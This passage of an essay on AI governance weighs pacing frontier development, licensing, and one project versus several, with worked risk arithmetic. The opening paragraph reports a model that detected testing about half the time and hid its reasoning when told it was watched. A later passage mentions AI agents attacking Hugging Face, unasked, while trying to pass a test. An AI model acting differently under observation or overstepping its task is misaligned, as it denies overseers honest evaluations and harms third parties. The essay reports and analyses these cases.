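People also need to learn something during the wait. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. She says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. People might learn little more from ninety days of tests that a model can recognise than from fourteen days of them.

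Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is much shorter than the decade or more in Plan A, which illustrates how little one company can do alone. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI said in the 2025 revision of its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections.

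An agreement among companies might allow longer delays, but it could be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses that risk. Such agreements deserve suspicion, since a pact that gives researchers time can also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

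### Who would control the speed?

Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he also thinks the rules would favor established companies that can afford large legal teams. Karpf (2026) had made a related point about the first essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he wants regulation. But he doesn't think Anthropic's chief executive should decide how fast everyone develops AI, because Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

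Le Pogam has a commercial interest of his own, but his worry about officials is reasonable given that in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off two models without giving detailed reasons. A law with published standards and a right of appeal would be better. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal law that would stop states from making their own rules. Without such a law, a captured federal agency would not be the only authority. The embedded evaluators would also help if the companies couldn't choose them.

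Amodei's plan would therefore somewhat reduce the risk of losing control, and would concentrate power less than Plan A would. Its prospects in Washington look poor for now. In the July interview quoted by Zvi, Trump's adviser Krishnan also said that a central licensing agency was "never, never going to happen under President Trump".

OpenAI published a rival proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal argues for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, and for proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each new threshold. It also rejects a race with a single winner. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally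 likely next tokens.

A limit on ability addresses both dangers more directly than a limit on speed, because no owner could legally have an AI far beyond everyone else's understanding. But measuring ability by perplexity may repeat the mistake Buterin saw in SB 1047. Developers can train a model to plan, use tools and write better programs without making it much better at predicting text, so its perplexity could stay the same while it became far more dangerous. OpenAI says it would also use other evaluations, but it doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

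Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban that applied to every company and government would give nobody exclusive control, which fits d/acc better than licensing a few approved developers. But an American law wouldn't bind other countries, and enforcing a worldwide ban would require something like Plan A's inspections, but with no end date. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

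### Has Buterin given up on slowing AI?

Dobler reported on November 3, 2026, that Buterin thought trying to slow AI was hopeless. If the report is right, his view has changed greatly since January 2025, when he wanted the world to be able to pause AI. He still supported slower progress towards superintelligence in July 2025, in his reply to *AI 2027*.

He had become more suspicious of political campaigns by March 2026. In a post quoted by CryptoPotato, he said that making AI models refuse harmful requests was a weak solution that people could easily get around. He feared such efforts might lead governments to ban open-source systems or back one approved company, and warned that they "make the rest of the world your enemy". These are objections to particular kinds of regulation, and the soft pause avoids most of them because it treats every company and country alike.

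Buterin's essay of November 28 also gives little reason to think he opposes slowing down. He attacks Plan C partly because it tells careful companies to accelerate, and he treats horror at companies "still going full speed ahead" as a natural reaction to short timelines. According to EconoTimes, his alternative to Plan C includes oversight across national borders and cryptographic checks, which are also the main parts of the soft pause.

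It is unconfirmed that Buterin has abandoned the 2025 proposal, since Dobler's account is second-hand and Buterin does not withdraw it in any of these statements. He may think governments are unlikely to agree to a pause and still want the hardware for one. This matters to the critics who persuaded him, because without some way to slow AI, d/acc could offer them little besides liability rules and the hope that superintelligence takes longer to arrive than they expect.

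## How much should each danger count?

Two people can fear both misaligned AI and rule by a few, accept the same evidence, and still want opposite policies because they differ slightly about how likely each danger is.

### One project or five?

Suppose each frontier AI project has a chance p of losing control of its AI, and one such failure is enough to ruin everything. If the failures are independent, the chance that n projects all avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose also that the chance of somebody using frontier AI to seize lasting power is 30 percent with one project but only 5 percent with five, because the other four could resist. If a stands for that chance, and the two dangers are independent of each other, the total risk is:

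1 − (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − a)

All of these inputs are invented. Five projects are safer than one when p is below about 7.4 percent, and one is safer when p is higher. When p is 5 percent, the total risk is 33.5 percent with one project and 26.5 percent with five. When p is 10 percent, the total risk is 37 percent with one project and 43.9 percent with five.

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5 percent should oppose a single project, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should support one. Both are very worried about AI, and nobody has good enough evidence to tell which number is right.

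If five independent projects each have a 7.4 percent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 32 percent. Buterin's 2024 estimate of 8 or 9 percent for a terrible outcome from AI is below that, and Geoffrey Irving's 50 percent for extinction is above it. Neither was estimating the risk from five such projects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that experts fall on both sides of that figure.

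Rob Wiblin, whose own estimate of the risk was around 10 percent, called this "almost a maximally inconvenient probability" when he interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours. He said the benefits of faster AI would easily outweigh a risk of one in 1,000, but carrying on would be crazy if the risk were one in two. He found it unclear what to do if it was between 1 and 10 percent. Buterin compared this to Covid. People would have ignored Covid if it had been no worse than flu, and they would have agreed to close everything early if it had killed 45 percent of those infected. Because it was in between, they fought over how to respond.

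### Which assumptions change the answer?

At p = 10 percent, one project looked safer than five. Several plausible changes reverse that result, and one makes it stronger:

| Change to the assumptions | Total risk with one project | Total risk with five projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| Defences contain half of all failures | 33.5% | 26.5% |
| About half of each project's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 37.0% | 31.1% |
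| All of each project's risk comes from a shared flaw | 37.0% | 14.5% |
| A project without rivals is careful enough to halve its own p | 33.5% | 43.9% |

Defences that contain half of all failures have the same effect as halving p, so the answer doesn't change until p reaches 14.7 percent. Buterin's disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo about defences therefore matters a great deal to the choice between one project and several.

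If every developer trains AI the same way and makes the same mistake, their projects will tend to fail together or not at all. Four extra projects then add little risk of losing control, but they still make it harder for anyone to seize power. This argument is slightly awkward for d/acc, which values different groups trying different approaches. Variety makes it more likely that somebody notices a mistake, but it also creates more separate ways to fail.

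Racing has the opposite effect. If a project without rivals has a 5 percent chance of losing control, five competing projects are more dangerous than one if competition raises each one's chance above 6.9 percent. Skipped safety tests could plausibly cause that increase of less than two percentage points. So someone who thinks the race makes companies even moderately careless has good reason to want fewer companies in it.

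The 5 percent chance of abuse with five projects may also be too low. If all five were in the same country, its government might be able to take control of all of them. Raising that chance to 20 percent lowers the flipping point to 3.3 percent. Five projects therefore offer much less protection under one government than they would if spread across governments that can resist one another.

The arithmetic also treats the two dangers as unrelated, but a ruler who can trust his AI needs human officials less. Better alignment might therefore lower p while raising the chance of abuse.

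### Who would be running the project?

The 30 percent chance of abuse depends on who would be in charge. Someone who trusts that government might say 10 percent, and would prefer a single project whenever p is above 1.3 percent. Someone who distrusts it might say 50 percent, and would prefer five projects until p reached 14.8 percent. These two people could agree about misalignment and still disagree about policy if p were between those two thresholds.

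Wiblin suspected that many online arguments about whether AI could go rogue are really about trust in authority. He thought people who already fear Big Brother are reluctant to accept that misalignment is a serious risk because the idea seems to support central control, while people who mostly trust authority can accept it comfortably. He traced his own trust to growing up in Australia with a fairly good government and kind parents and teachers, whereas Buterin replied that he was from Russia.

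Naam cites AI researcher Sebastien Krier's similar observation that people from totalitarian countries tend to fear concentrated power more than dispersed power. Naam's father discovered how much Egypt's government had lied to him only after he moved to the United States and read uncensored books.

These histories help explain why Naam and Wiblin disagree, but they don't show who is right. Naam's family knows firsthand something Wiblin has only read about, while Wiblin's experience is evidence that some governments deserve trust. Neither history is much help in judging a government with superintelligence, because that government would no longer need the voters and officials who had kept it honest.

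Buterin offered a better test. He said many people might accept their own government running the world, so they should imagine a major government picked at random, such as the American, Russian or Chinese one. An American might put the chance of abuse at 10 percent for a project in Washington and 50 percent for one in Beijing, while someone in China might reverse those estimates. Buterin thinks such distrust drives a large part of international politics, including many countries' bans on American technology. It will be hard to persuade everyone else to support a plan that only works for people who trust the winner.

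### Is lasting tyranny as bad as extinction?

The total risk counts extinction and tyranny as equally bad. That is a moral judgement, and small changes to it also change the answer. If every loss of control ends in extinction and p is 5 percent, five projects are better only if lasting tyranny is at least 72 percent as bad as extinction. If p is 10 percent, tyranny must be at least about 1.3 times as bad as extinction.

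Suppose a good future is worth 100 points and extinction is worth zero. If permanent dictatorship is worth 20, because people still fall in love, raise children and enjoy their food, it loses 80 of the 100 points and is 80 percent as bad as extinction. If life under dictatorship is so miserable that this future is worth −50, it loses 150 points and is one and a half times as bad as extinction. Five projects are better at 80 percent when p is 5 percent but not when it is 10 percent, while at 150 percent they are better for both values of p.

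Verdon, the founder of e/acc, seems to take the bleaker view. Interviewed on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he described a world government that uses a single AI to manufacture consent for anything it wants, and said "I would rather die than let that outcome happen". He may choose death for himself, but that doesn't entitle him to choose it for everyone else, and most people who lived under the worst dictators of the twentieth century tried hard to stay alive. He also immediately suggested moving to Mars instead, which assumes that the tyranny would let him leave, whereas nobody could escape the dictatorship that Buterin fears, even in space.

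People who care about future generations have a further reason to consider extinction worse than dictatorship, since extinction prevents those generations from existing. Under a dictatorship they would at least be born, and some might one day be free. Someone who doesn't count the loss of people who are never born will see a smaller difference. But if life under the dictatorship is worse than no life at all, future generations are a reason to consider dictatorship worse, because each one adds to the harm.

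The comparison depends heavily on how long the dictatorship lasts. If a lasting dictatorship is worth 20 points, but there is an even chance that it collapses early enough for a good future to follow, the expected loss falls from 80 points to 40. One project is then the better choice even when p is only 5 percent.

A government would have to be extremely stable to be permanent. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has about a 37 percent chance of surviving for a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for a thousand years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, it would need to cut its yearly chance of falling to about 0.01 percent. AI might make that possible by removing the usual causes of collapse, such as disloyal generals and disputed successions. Nobody has tested whether it could, whereas extinction would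 be permanent without any such assumption about technology.

A tyranny that lasted long enough might end in extinction anyway, which would make the two outcomes less distinct. Verdon expects a controlled society to stop exploring new technology, and imagines it failing to develop a defence against an asteroid that later wipes it out. But large asteroid impacts are extremely rare, so the regime would probably have many thousands of years to fall or change course.

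Extinction should probably count for more than an ordinary dictatorship, even a very long one. That is much harder to say of a regime that is both cruel and impossible to remove. So people who fear tyranny most have to defend their view of how permanent it would be as well as how likely it is.

### Putting misalignment first

If p is 50 percent, the total risk is 65 percent with one project and 97 percent with five. Someone who is very worried about misalignment therefore has reason to prefer one project to five, but even one is far too dangerous to support.

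This helps explain why many of those most afraid of misalignment want no superintelligence at all. Zvi says that not building it is the only plan he knows that avoids handing control to AI and is not "at least as doomed or cursed". He thinks the known alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last, but he would welcome a better plan. He would therefore presumably change his mind if someone found a stable way for people to stay in charge of superintelligence, but not if they only promised to work it out later. Nate Soares, who thinks the most likely result of building superintelligence is that everyone dies, would need strong evidence that p had fallen a long way to change his mind.

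Banning all projects would remove both terms in the arithmetic, but someone would have to enforce the ban. Hsu argues that controlling AI requires a world government, because if even Singapore were free to continue, it would win, and that whoever runs that government could control everyone. Verdon adds that centralised power attracts people who want power for themselves, even if honest people set it up.

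Even if enforcing a ban brought a 20 percent chance of tyranny, the ban would be less dangerous than one project or five when p is 5 percent. The true chance of tyranny might be lower, because the inspectors enforcing the ban wouldn't have a superintelligence themselves. Hsu is right that a ban with gaps would eventually fail, but building frontier AI takes very large computing clusters, so governments could begin with the few countries that have them. The comparison also leaves out the good that AI might have done without a ban, which Verdon considers the largest loss.

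### Putting concentration first

Naam says that concentrated power "is the greatest risk" and that spreading AI can make people safer. He sees AI as an information technology, more like the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone than nuclear weapons. He quotes a 1501 decree in which Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and concluded that the Church had to control the presses. Naam thinks the pope was right to be afraid, but only for the Church, since Martin Luther later used the press to break its monopoly.

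The story is good evidence that rulers exaggerate dangers to protect themselves. It's weaker evidence about AI because, unlike a printing press, an AI system could do things nobody asked it to do.

Naam in effect treats p as close to zero. If p were exactly zero, the total risk would be 30 percent with one project and 5 percent with five, so five would clearly be safer. He also hopes that people will use their AIs to check one another's, which would make p lower for five projects than for one. That could work if the checking systems are honest and don't share the flaw they are looking for.

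Naam says he would reconsider if he came to believe that a single AI model could pose "a material extinction risk". The attack on Hugging Face doesn't meet that condition, since the agents were trying to pass a test and OpenAI stopped them. But AI systems did carry out a serious attack that nobody had requested, which should bring someone with Naam's view at least a little closer to reconsidering.

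Naam's condition doesn't make clear how large a "material" risk is, and at 7.4 percent per project, a single project would already be safer under the original assumptions. A more serious problem is that the evidence could come too late. If the first convincing evidence came from a model with open weights, nobody could recall the model even if Naam changed his mind. Supporters of a single project might likewise discover that its leaders were abusing their power only when nobody could remove them. Each side therefore needs a warning sign that would appear while people could still change course. For Naam, this might be a laboratory test in which a model repeatedly escaped strong controls, and for supporters of a single project, it might be the project's refusal to admit inspectors.

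### Buterin and Verdon

Buterin and Verdon debated these questions on a podcast from a16z crypto, the crypto arm of Andreessen's venture capital firm. The episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, aired on March 25, 2026. Their discussion included whether people can steer acceleration at all.

According to Coinlive, Buterin named two main risks. One was that powerful AI would fall into the wrong hands and cause a catastrophe. The other, which he said keeps him awake at night, was permanent authoritarian control that nobody could escape. He sounds closer to Naam than to Zvi in this account, but it doesn't show how he would rank tyranny against misaligned AI, because the risk he ranked below tyranny was misuse by people.

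Verdon also fears domination. He told Manifold that the greatest danger is "a huge gap in capabilities", because a company or country far ahead could predict everyone else's behaviour and control them. He opposes merging AI companies with the state, partly because he expects that each country would have a single powerful AI, and that these AIs would compete and cause large wars. He wants people to have a right to own computing hardware for AI, similar to the US Second Amendment right to own guns. Like Buterin, he wants everybody to own and control a personal AI.

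Verdon and Buterin disagree about how to keep the gap small. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a second-hand account of the debate, reports Verdon's view that broad technological acceleration is the best remedy for monopoly. It notes that the internet spread information widely for a time, before a few platforms gained control of much of it. Buterin had raised a deeper objection with 80,000 Hours in 2024, saying that the worst case would be a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplied computing power by 100. Whoever found it could use it to find the next improvements first and then take over. If progress comes in leaps like that, going faster could create the gap that Verdon fears.

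Verdon is much less worried than Buterin about AI acting on its own. In an interview with Manifold weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, he described current systems as "stateless machines" that start up with some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, with little or no interest in surviving. The agents in that attack did show little interest in their own survival, so Verdon was partly right, but a group of agents can evidently pursue a goal for much longer than any one of them runs.

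He also argues that people who dwell on AI doom make it more likely, just as someone who studies dangerous viruses might cause a laboratory leak. That is a fair warning about some dangerous research, but it is a poor reason to stop thinking about a risk, because engineers don't make bridges safer by ignoring how they might collapse.

The two men may also disagree about what would be lost, which no evidence about p could settle. Verdon wants a morality that doesn't depend on whether a mind runs on brain cells or silicon, and he judges a civilisation's progress largely by how much energy it captures. He hopes for a partnership between people and machines, but says he is at peace with a future that also contains machines with no connection to humans. Replacing people with AI would therefore probably seem a smaller loss to him than to Buterin, who objects even to a future in which people survive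 as well-treated pets.

Verdon comes closest to naming a condition when he discusses regulation, where he thinks having none is best "until we figure out" how AI really works. Zvi starts from much the same ignorance but concludes that people should not build superintelligence. Verdon's rule would make sense if mistakes were easy to correct, but it gives no protection if the first serious mistake is irreversible. He used to want no centralisation at all, but now accepts that some balance is important, with a few broad rules set at the top, much as a central bank sets an interest rate. He runs Extropic, which develops new AI hardware, so he has a commercial interest in light regulation.

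### How much delay is worth it?

According to Coinlive, Buterin said in the debate that he isn't against AGI but thinks it would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year one unacceptable.

Some invented numbers show how one person can hold both views. Suppose AGI would save ten million lives a year. A four-year delay would then lead to 40 million deaths, or 0.5 percent of the world's eight billion people. If only people alive today count, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. At the same rate, a 400-year delay would lead to four billion deaths, so it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 50 percentage points. Buterin never estimated the risk of extinction to be that high. Someone who gave great weight to future generations could accept a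 much longer delay, because they would count extinction as the loss of far more than eight billion lives.

His preference for four extra years doesn't depend on which danger is worse, because he thinks the time would help with both. In a post from early 2026, as summarised by Erdscribe, he set two conditions for a good future. People must not permanently lose their power, whether to AI systems or to other people, and the world must not blow up, whether through superintelligence or because attack outpaces defence. He therefore groups a takeover by AI with rule by a few if people survive, and treats mass destruction as a separate failure.

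Conditions like these rule out any plan that fixes one problem by giving up on the other. But every available plan carries some risk of both, so Buterin still has to weigh probabilities. Unlike Naam, he hasn't named a specific discovery that would change his mind. But slower AI progress lowered his estimate of the chance of doom in 2024, so faster progress should raise it. He has also said he would support a soft pause if he became convinced that legal liability was not enough. His doubt in the debate was about whether humanity is really able to choose the eight-year path.
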